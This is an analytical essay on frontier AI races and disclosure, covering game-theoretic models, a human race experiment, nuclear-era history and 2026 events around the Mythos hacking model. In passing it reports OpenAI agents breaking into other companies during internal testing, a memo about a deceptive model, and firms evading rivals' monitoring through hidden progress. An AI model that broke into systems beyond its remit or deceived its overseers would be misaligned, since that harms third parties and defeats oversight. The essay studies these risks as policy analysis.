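As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, both kinds of race get safer, but the public one improves faster. In a close public race, the two states perform almost equally well, so small changes in performance have their largest effect on the odds. A fall in decisiveness therefore greatly reduces what each state gains by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the eventual winner is usually so far ahead that a modest fall in decisiveness hardly changes its chances, and it has little reason to change its behaviour. Weak states also keep cutting corners, because each hopes that its rival is weak too.

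In a simulation with enmity set to 0.9 and the highest capability set to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer when m was below 6 and riskier when it was above 6. Nobody has measured m for a real technology, so this threshold has no meaning outside the model.

They argue that decisiveness is low when researchers don't know which approach will work, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and the United States then spent heavily and took risks it might have avoided earlier. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made any government hurry.

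*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar contest between two countries that can race or accept a moratorium, but it replaces decisiveness with a parameter for technological uncertainty. If two countries are equally matched and one races while the other pauses, the racing country's chance of winning is 82% when uncertainty is 0.1 but 57% when it is 0.5, so greater uncertainty makes breaking a moratorium less tempting.

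Frontier AI has features of both kinds of race. Each new model builds on the last, which suggests high decisiveness. But OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at the frontier after the training pauses of 2026, so a lead of a few weeks evidently doesn't settle the outcome. Decisiveness would rise if AI took over most AI research, because a company with slightly better models could use them to pull further ahead. A disclosure suggesting that this is about to happen may therefore convince competitors that a small lead matters more than they had thought, as well as showing them who is ahead.

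### Does a large gap calm the follower?

The most reassuring result in these models is that news of a large gap makes the race safer, but in the example only the leader becomes careful. The rival at 0.05 sets its safety at 0.1 and would almost certainly cause a disaster if it won. It does no harm only because it always loses.

That is a strong assumption for AI, where a trailing company can cause an accident during its own tests. Emery-Xu and his co-authors considered a version in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the risk. They found that the race became more dangerous as the loser's precautions mattered more, whatever the states knew about each other. Each state was less careful because it got less of the benefit of its own caution.

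In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the same work, a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low. Learning that it is far behind may therefore lead a government to take more risks against an enemy, but make a company more cautious if its competitor is friendly.

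Historical cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and each has other explanations. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon secretly in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and his co-authors contrast this with Sputnik, which revealed a close competitor, and with the missile gap, in which Soviet boasts convinced the United States that it was behind.

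### When the danger itself changes behaviour

The disclosures so far have all been about capability. Information about danger fits better into the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, soon after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing.

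Both firms face a hazard only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and face no danger, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, but a constant hazard λ reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing pays at least as much as racing when:

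λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing.

If α − β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and r = 0.5 a year, the critical hazard is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and pacing is worth 1/0.3, or 3.33 years of current profit. With a hazard of 0.1, which means nearly a 10% chance of disaster in the first year, racing is worth 1/0.2 = 5, so both firms prefer to race. With a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/0.4 = 2.5, so both prefer to pace. These firms count only their own lost profits. They would pace at a lower hazard if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

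### Two possible outcomes at the same level of danger

A hazard above the critical level makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Racing can remain an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, which is 0.5 when α is 1 and β is 0.6. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms could therefore either pace or race.

A firm that expects its rival to race gains little by slowing down. The rival pushes the frontier above the threshold anyway, so both firms still face the danger, and the cautious one also loses ground. A leader can gain a short period of safety by waiting for its rival to catch up, but the danger returns as soon as the rival passes the threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that waits gets 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. But a firm that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too. Both firms prefer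 the outcome in which they both pace, but neither can bring it about alone.

Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard from the start, and they do not model news about it. Reading a frightening disclosure as a jump in the hazard from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore applies their model to a case they did not analyze. If an incident convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.3, racing would no longer be the only possible outcome, but each firm would still need some reason to expect the other to pace. The employees' statement of July 2026 may have helped provide one. If only one firm believed the news, the other would still prefer to race.

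The timing of the news would also matter. Suppose the two firms are already above the threshold when they learn that the hazard is 0.3. If they pause, their existing models stay dangerous and their profits stop growing. On the same numbers, they will wait for safety research to catch up only if it takes less than about eight months. Otherwise they race on, although they would have paced if they had heard the news earlier.

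Progress in safety research can make restraint more likely, as fear can. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the critical hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.08, so a hazard of 0.1 is enough to make pacing possible. A company that published a better method of controlling its models might therefore encourage restraint without making anyone more afraid.

### Hidden progress

In the basic model, each firm can see what the other is doing. Both firms pace because each knows that if it sped up, the other would see this and speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, where a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model some time later.

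A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts to race. A firm therefore gains more from cheating when the lag is longer. With α at 1, β at 0.6 and a hazard of 0.3, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 14 months. If the hazard is 0.22, only just above the critical level, the longest tolerable lag is about 12 weeks. Firms that fear a greater hazard can tolerate a longer lag because racing is less attractive to them, even with a head start.

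Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. METR's staff at Anthropic might do this, although Anthropic can still require them to redact what they publish.

The lag model unrealistically assumes that an AI system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during internal testing. If the model allowed for such accidents, a firm would have more reason not to race in secret, and its rival would be exposed to a danger it could not see.

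Players can do different things with information in these models, which is why these results seem to contradict the curse of too much information. In the earlier models each state chooses its level of safety once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the firms keep reacting to each other, so seeing each other's capabilities lets them enforce restraint. Capability information is therefore more useful to companies that are trying to restrain each other than to states that expect a single all-out race.

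### If everyone published everything

Gan (2026) examines method information in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which several labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds. A lab's chance of winning a commercial prize depends on when each lab reaches a very advanced level of AI, according to a formula like the one Emery-Xu and his co-authors use.

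In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons between cases are more useful than the figure itself. Decisiveness again has a large effect. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, the labs take 29 months and the risk falls to 49%, while if it is twice as sensitive, they take less than 15 months and the risk rises to 81%.

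Gan then supposes that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so none can improve its chance of winning by going faster. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab takes into account all the danger its work adds. The labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

Real publication falls well short of this. Labs delay their releases and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. A single leaked recipe might even have the opposite effect, because it would help followers catch up with the leader without giving anyone a reason to stop competing. When decisiveness is high, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

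### How people play a race game

All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, mostly to play in pairs as rival companies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also immediately earned more points, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them.

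Choosing Unsafe raised the chance that a player who won or tied would then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured people's general willingness to gamble separately, and it didn't predict how often people chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and people took somewhat more risks in it.

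The main findings came from analysis the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, however, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That analysis accounted for differences between pairs, so some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

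The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks, as the title claims, is weaker still. Four of the main regressions included a player's position in the race. Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play in only one of them, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. In the two simplest regressions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though the difference could have been due to chance.

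The experiment also can't show what disclosure does, because players could always see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. Hiding this information from some pairs would test the effect directly. Still, the results suggest that news of a rival cutting corners may encourage others to copy it, even when they would bear the consequences of an accident themselves. Frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people had, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

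### The chance of being found out

The points that players earned in each round come from an older model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). In that model, developers share a market in every round, and faster ones get more of it. But an unsafe developer may be "found out". Customers then reject its product, so it earns nothing in that round and a safe rival takes the whole market. The experiment left out this risk, so its points match the model's when the chance of being found out is zero.

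The risk of exposure can make safety the better choice for a developer. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns 1 point, while an unsafe one earns 2.4 if nobody finds out and nothing if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 60%, the unsafe developer earns 0.96 points on average, slightly less than it would earn by being safe.

Exposure restrains developers only while ordinary sales matter more than winning the race. Suppose the final prize is 10,000 points. If a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish the race, an unsafe developer that beats it gets the equivalent of 150 points a round from the prize, and losing 2.4 points to a scandal hardly matters. If a safe developer needs a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 points a round, and exposure matters a great deal. The model therefore implies that whistleblowers and incident reports restrain developers least when they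 think they are close to winning.

It also assumes that customers leave an unsafe developer. It is not clear that they did in 2026. Less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, demand for GPT-6 Astra left the company short of computing power.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a developer deciding whether to disclose. Competitors either know each other's capabilities or don't. Emery-Xu and colleagues say their model omits voluntary disclosure, spying, agreements, changes in decisiveness during a race, and the choice of whether to enter it. Voluntary disclosure could change the results considerably. A leader with a large lead has a reason to reveal it, since that may discourage rivals, while one with a small lead has a reason to keep quiet. Rivals might then take silence as a sign that the race is close.

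Real leaks are also one-sided. In the example with the leader at 0.95, suppose that only the leader's capability leaks and that the leader keeps its safety at 0.5. A rival at 0.77 would then know that it could win by setting its safety just under 0.32, and it would do so, raising the risk of disaster from 50% to about 68%. The leader would probably expect this and cut its safety too, but would have to guess by how much.

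A single disclosure can reveal both danger and capability, as the invented memo about a deceptive model did, but the race models treat the two separately. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that states are more careful when a disaster would harm them more, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard favours pacing, but neither model includes an announcement that makes the danger look greater and the race look closer. The effect of such an announcement would presumably depend on which belief changed more, and the models give no way to determine that.

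Competitors may also be unsure what the leader would do after winning. The race models reduce this uncertainty to a fixed level of enmity. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and its rival doesn't know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leading state needs to show that it would not, but publishing its capabilities doesn't show this, because a state that planned to dominate its rival could publish the same figures.

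## Imitation after a capability is shown to be possible

In most race models, news about a rival changes how much risk a competitor takes but not its abilities. Real competitors can also learn from the news what is worth building. An existence proof, which is evidence that something can be done, is valuable even without any hint of how to do it, because research money often goes into approaches that fail.

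Suppose a company could spend $1 billion trying to build a new kind of AI that would earn it $3 billion. If it puts its chance of success at 25%, it expects to get back $750 million, so it doesn't try. Then a rival announces that it has built one. The company still doesn't know how to build it, but it now puts its own chance at 80%. It expects to get back $2.4 billion and starts work.

The announcement could also make success worth less, because the rival reaches customers first. If success were now worth only $1.2 billion, the company would expect $960 million and stay out. Sam Altman hoped for a similar effect in October 2022, when he proposed to OpenAI's board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. According to the email, which Willison (2026) quoted after it emerged in a lawsuit, he thought the release would discourage others from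 releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

To copy a method, a rival needs a description of it, perhaps from a paper, a spy or a former employee. Distillation requires access to a better model's outputs but no knowledge of how its developer built it. A company can keep its method secret and restrict access to its model, but once it tells the public what the model can do, rivals learn that the capability is possible.

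### Flerov and the missing papers

Secrecy can also reveal that something is possible. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission. Linda Hall Library recounts that he found nothing from Britain, the United States or Germany in the previous two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. TIME also reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

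Flerov had evidence that other governments thought a bomb was feasible, which is weaker than proof that it was. Stalin's government had better evidence. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. They took the idea more seriously when spies reported, soon after the German invasion of June 1941, that Britain and the United States were making a huge effort to build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* dates Flerov's recall from the front to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his guess.

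Soviet physicists had already got the idea of an atomic bomb from open science. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military work on uranium in February 1941, relying mostly on papers published abroad. The government acted once it believed that other countries were spending heavily on a bomb.

### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

The Soviet project stayed fairly small until August 1945. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but the historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin did not grasp the weapon's importance until the Americans used it. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, but it also showed that the United States was willing to use one, and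 the end of the war freed Soviet scientists and factories for the work.

On 12 August 1945 the American government published a history of its atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to settle what scientists could discuss in public. The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium and produced plutonium in reactors, but not how to design the bomb. Other countries could therefore learn which lines of research would work. An early printing mentioned that a product of fission had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. A later edition omitted the sentence, and the Soviet translators noticed the omission, much as Flerov had noticed the missing papers on fission.

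Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States used against Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which is plausible because Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951. Another historian, Michael Gordin, gives the Smyth Report more weight, since Beria let very few scientists see the intelligence but all of them could read the report. None of this information could make up for the country's shortage of uranium, which slowed the project.

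On Holloway's account, Hiroshima did most to determine how hard Stalin tried, and espionage then shortened the work.

Warnings can also attract imitators. In April 1999, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. However, former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to a 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo.

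### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model reasoned at length before answering, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview.

Besides showing that o1 worked, OpenAI had disclosed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step. It also published graphs showing that results kept improving as it used more computing power for training or gave the model longer to think. But it kept the details of its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning made it hard to distil, or train another model on, though OpenAI later said it had evidence that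 DeepSeek had distilled its models.

In February 2024, before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning technique for mathematical problems that it later used to train R1. Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Seeing that o1 worked therefore probably didn't give DeepSeek the idea, but it may have persuaded the company to devote more of its scarce chips to this approach.

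By the day R1 came out, four months after o1, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot had also released reasoning models. At least some of these companies must have been close already, because that is a short time to start from nothing, even though the timing looks like a rush to imitate o1.

Rivals may also have had an earlier hint. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters later linked Q* to the project that became o1. Rivals could learn little from the leak beyond the fact that a model had solved some school-level mathematics. R1 appeared 14 months after the leak, but DeepSeek had published its technique less than three months after it, too soon for the leak to have been the main cause.

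### How long rivals took to match Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentioned reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But Axios reported the day after the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for selected companies.

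On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos. OpenAI seemed to have caught up in just over three weeks.

The gap was wider than that, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests and put the version that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Those figures put OpenAI roughly four months behind Anthropic, although the margin of error for Mythos alone ran from three to 13 months.

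OpenAI began building GPT-5.5 before the leak of 26 March, so the model was not a response to the leak or to the later announcement. By 25 March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* had reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining the model, then called Spud. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities. OpenAI had done most of the work before the Mythos disclosures, though they could still have changed when and how it released the model.

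Chinese developers were further behind, though how far depends on the test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, whereas the developer of a closed model controls access to it. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which researchers rated GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos at finding some kinds of bugs. In AISI's broader tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, all of which were weaker than Mythos. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

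Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed it was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 in one set of programming tests. It also reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead.

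A joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The evaluators also noted that four publicly available closed models had completed the 32-step attack by then, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

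| Model | Time after the Mythos announcement | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 weeks | Completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | About 10 weeks | Reached step 11 on average |
| Kimi K3 | About 14 weeks | Completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average |

K3 was probably under way before April too, since a model with 2.7 trillion parameters would be hard to plan and train from scratch in 100 days. Other efforts look more like responses to Mythos. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In August Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) mentioned reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was developing a rival to Mythos. Both companies would have wanted a better model anyway, but Anthropic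 had shown them a specific level of capability to aim for.

### Would rivals race anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, used to think that announcing AI milestones would make rivals race harder. In April 2025, he explained his change of mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He now expected rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and thought the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

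On this view, secrecy mainly prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes. A few dozen people would have to decide whether a system was safe, and they would be under pressure to believe that it was. Kokotajlo suggested that companies publish their best internal test results and their arguments that their systems are safe. He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to internal models, but not to their weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. He was not confident in these proposals and accepted that they would help some bad actors.

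The Soviet case supports only half of his argument. Stalin knew about the bomb from his spies, but he did not make an all-out effort to build one until after Hiroshima. A leader can doubt or ignore a secret report more easily than a public demonstration. A disclosure could therefore speed up another country's programme even if that country's government already had the facts.

Chinese AI companies may have less room to speed up than Stalin did, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. Gordon reported that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company had concentrated on efficiency because it could not simply use more computing power. News of an American breakthrough would not give Moonshot more chips, unless Beijing responded by directing more of the country's supply to the company.

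Among American competitors, the history of GPT-5.5 fits Kokotajlo's view well, because OpenAI was already giving up a consumer product to build its next model. But companies are probably worse than states at spying on each other, so they learn more from a public announcement. They can also use a rival's success to raise money.

A company that uses every chip it has can still go faster by doing less safety work. A company that has just learned it is behind would be tempted to cut monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's. There is no public evidence that a competitor made such a cut because of Mythos, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one.

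Developers of open-weight models may gain more from access to a rival's model than from news about it. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of distilling its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* said the test results of Moonshot's K3 supported the allegations. This is plausible, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and put safeguards on Fable 5, so a company that distilled its public models would pick up much more ordinary programming skill than hacking skill. But K3 may be weaker at hacking simply because Moonshot put less effort into it.

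If distillation is the explanation, Anthropic slowed imitation by withholding Mythos, even though everyone knew what the model could do, but not for long. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of the long hacking tasks in one test suite. Closed models began to do so early in 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 had since reached the same threshold. Outsiders can also get around access restrictions. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

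Publishing test scores, as Kokotajlo proposes, would give a distiller nothing to train on, but his proposal to give 10,000 outside researchers accounts would create many more ways to obtain a model's outputs, even with monitoring.

Imitators also do not have to copy a rival's precautions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos and cut off anyone who misused it, but a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

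## Disclosures read abroad as proof of a lead

A company copies a rival's model mainly to win customers. A government that hears about the same model also has to consider whether another state could use it as a weapon, so it may respond even when its own companies would have waited.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, because they can't be sure it will use the weapons only for defence. They arm too, and the first state then faces stronger neighbours. This can happen even if nobody wants a war.

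Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, because a state that waits may lose. It is also worse when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Tanks, unlike fortresses, can be used to invade as well as defend.

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos, an AI model that finds security flaws, with defenders, but an attacker could use the same model to find a way in. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become unless they share guardrails, according to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

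Suppose an American company announces a model that can break into most networks. A foreign government might conclude that the Americans are ahead. It would then give its own developers more money and chips, or help them copy the model. If it thought it could not catch up, it might ask for talks in the hope of limiting the leader.

The same government might instead conclude that the United States is preparing to attack it. It would then urgently need to repair its own networks, and it might also replace American software and plan how to retaliate. It could do all this without building an equally capable model.

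Or it might decide that such a model is dangerous whoever owns it, because criminals could steal it or its developer could lose control of it. It would then want to compare safety tests with the Americans and set up a hotline, and it might restrict its own companies. Only this one of the three conclusions clearly favours restraint, but a government can hold all of them at once. Its security service may see the model as a weapon, while its science ministry sees a gap to close. Attending safety talks therefore doesn't show which conclusion a country has reached.

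### Sputnik

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and most Americans took little notice. On 4 October the Soviets used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which anyone with a suitable radio could hear pass overhead. A second, much heavier satellite carried a dog into orbit in November. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the pad in front of television cameras.

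The technological gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was smaller than Sputnik made it look. The US Army had a rocket that could probably have put a satellite into orbit in 1956, but the government had given the job to a different project. President Eisenhower was much calmer than the public. Even so, within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and approved federal money for science education.

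### The Gaither Report

In the spring of 1957, Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts to examine a plan for fallout shelters. The panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, broadened its study to nuclear defence as a whole. It reported on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik, and warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended that the United States plan for 600 ICBMs instead of 80 and spend about $44 billion more over five years, including $25 billion on shelters.

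The report was top secret, but on 20 December Chalmers Roberts wrote in the *Washington Post* that it showed the country "in the gravest danger in its history". Eisenhower refused to release the text, so readers learned of the forecast without seeing how little evidence supported it.

The leak gave official backing to a fear that soon became known as the missile gap. In August 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. American intelligence agencies also badly overestimated the Soviet force, judging that year that it could reach 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

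In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union had actually deployed about four. The United States had several dozen ICBMs and was already sending submarines to sea with Polaris missiles, so the gap favoured the Americans.

By then Eisenhower had rejected the shelter programme, but he had ordered more ICBMs, put more bombers on alert and agreed to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the capacity to make Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

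Foreign governments also saw the correction. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength, and historians often count this weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, probably in part because the Americans had armed in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

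### How much did the leak matter?

The leak may have contributed little. Sputnik had frightened Americans 11 weeks earlier, and the Air Force wanted more missiles whatever the panel said. Americans had also worried about a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, before the panel existed. Within weeks of Sputnik, and before Roberts's article appeared, the Navy was working to bring Polaris forward from about 1963. The first submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

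Morton Halperin, who studied the panel in 1961, emphasised how much of its advice Eisenhower rejected. The historian David Snead credits it with more influence, but officials could read the secret report whether or not the *Post* covered it. Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, stresses a domestic motive for higher military spending, which appealed to voters in places that had lost defence jobs. The leak probably most helped politicians and officers who already wanted more missiles, because they could now cite the president's own advisers.

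The Gaither panel was right that American bombers were crowded onto too few bases and took too long to get off the ground, and dispersing them made a surprise attack less tempting. But it seriously overestimated Soviet technology. A close parallel to its report in AI would be a leaked American report that a Chinese company was about to take the lead. The Mythos announcement was more like Sputnik, because foreigners learned about a capability from the country that had it. British tests soon confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Chinese readers were therefore less likely than the panel to overestimate their rival's technology, though they could still misjudge its intentions.

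### What Chinese technologists and analysts wrote

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected Chinese reactions from the days after 7 April 2026. Few of the commentators doubted Anthropic's claims, although some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI" because Dario Amodei supports controls on chip exports.

Some commentators saw a danger to everyone. A column in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that a company has to reveal a threat to get people to defend against it. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that the model would let people with no skill carry out attacks that used to take experts months. He, too, thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first.

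Others were more worried about falling behind. Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, feared that if the best models stayed private, trailing companies could no longer distil them or even find out how they worked. It imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted Mythos to defend them. An influential technology account noted that Anthropic had told people exactly how strong its strongest model was without letting them use it.

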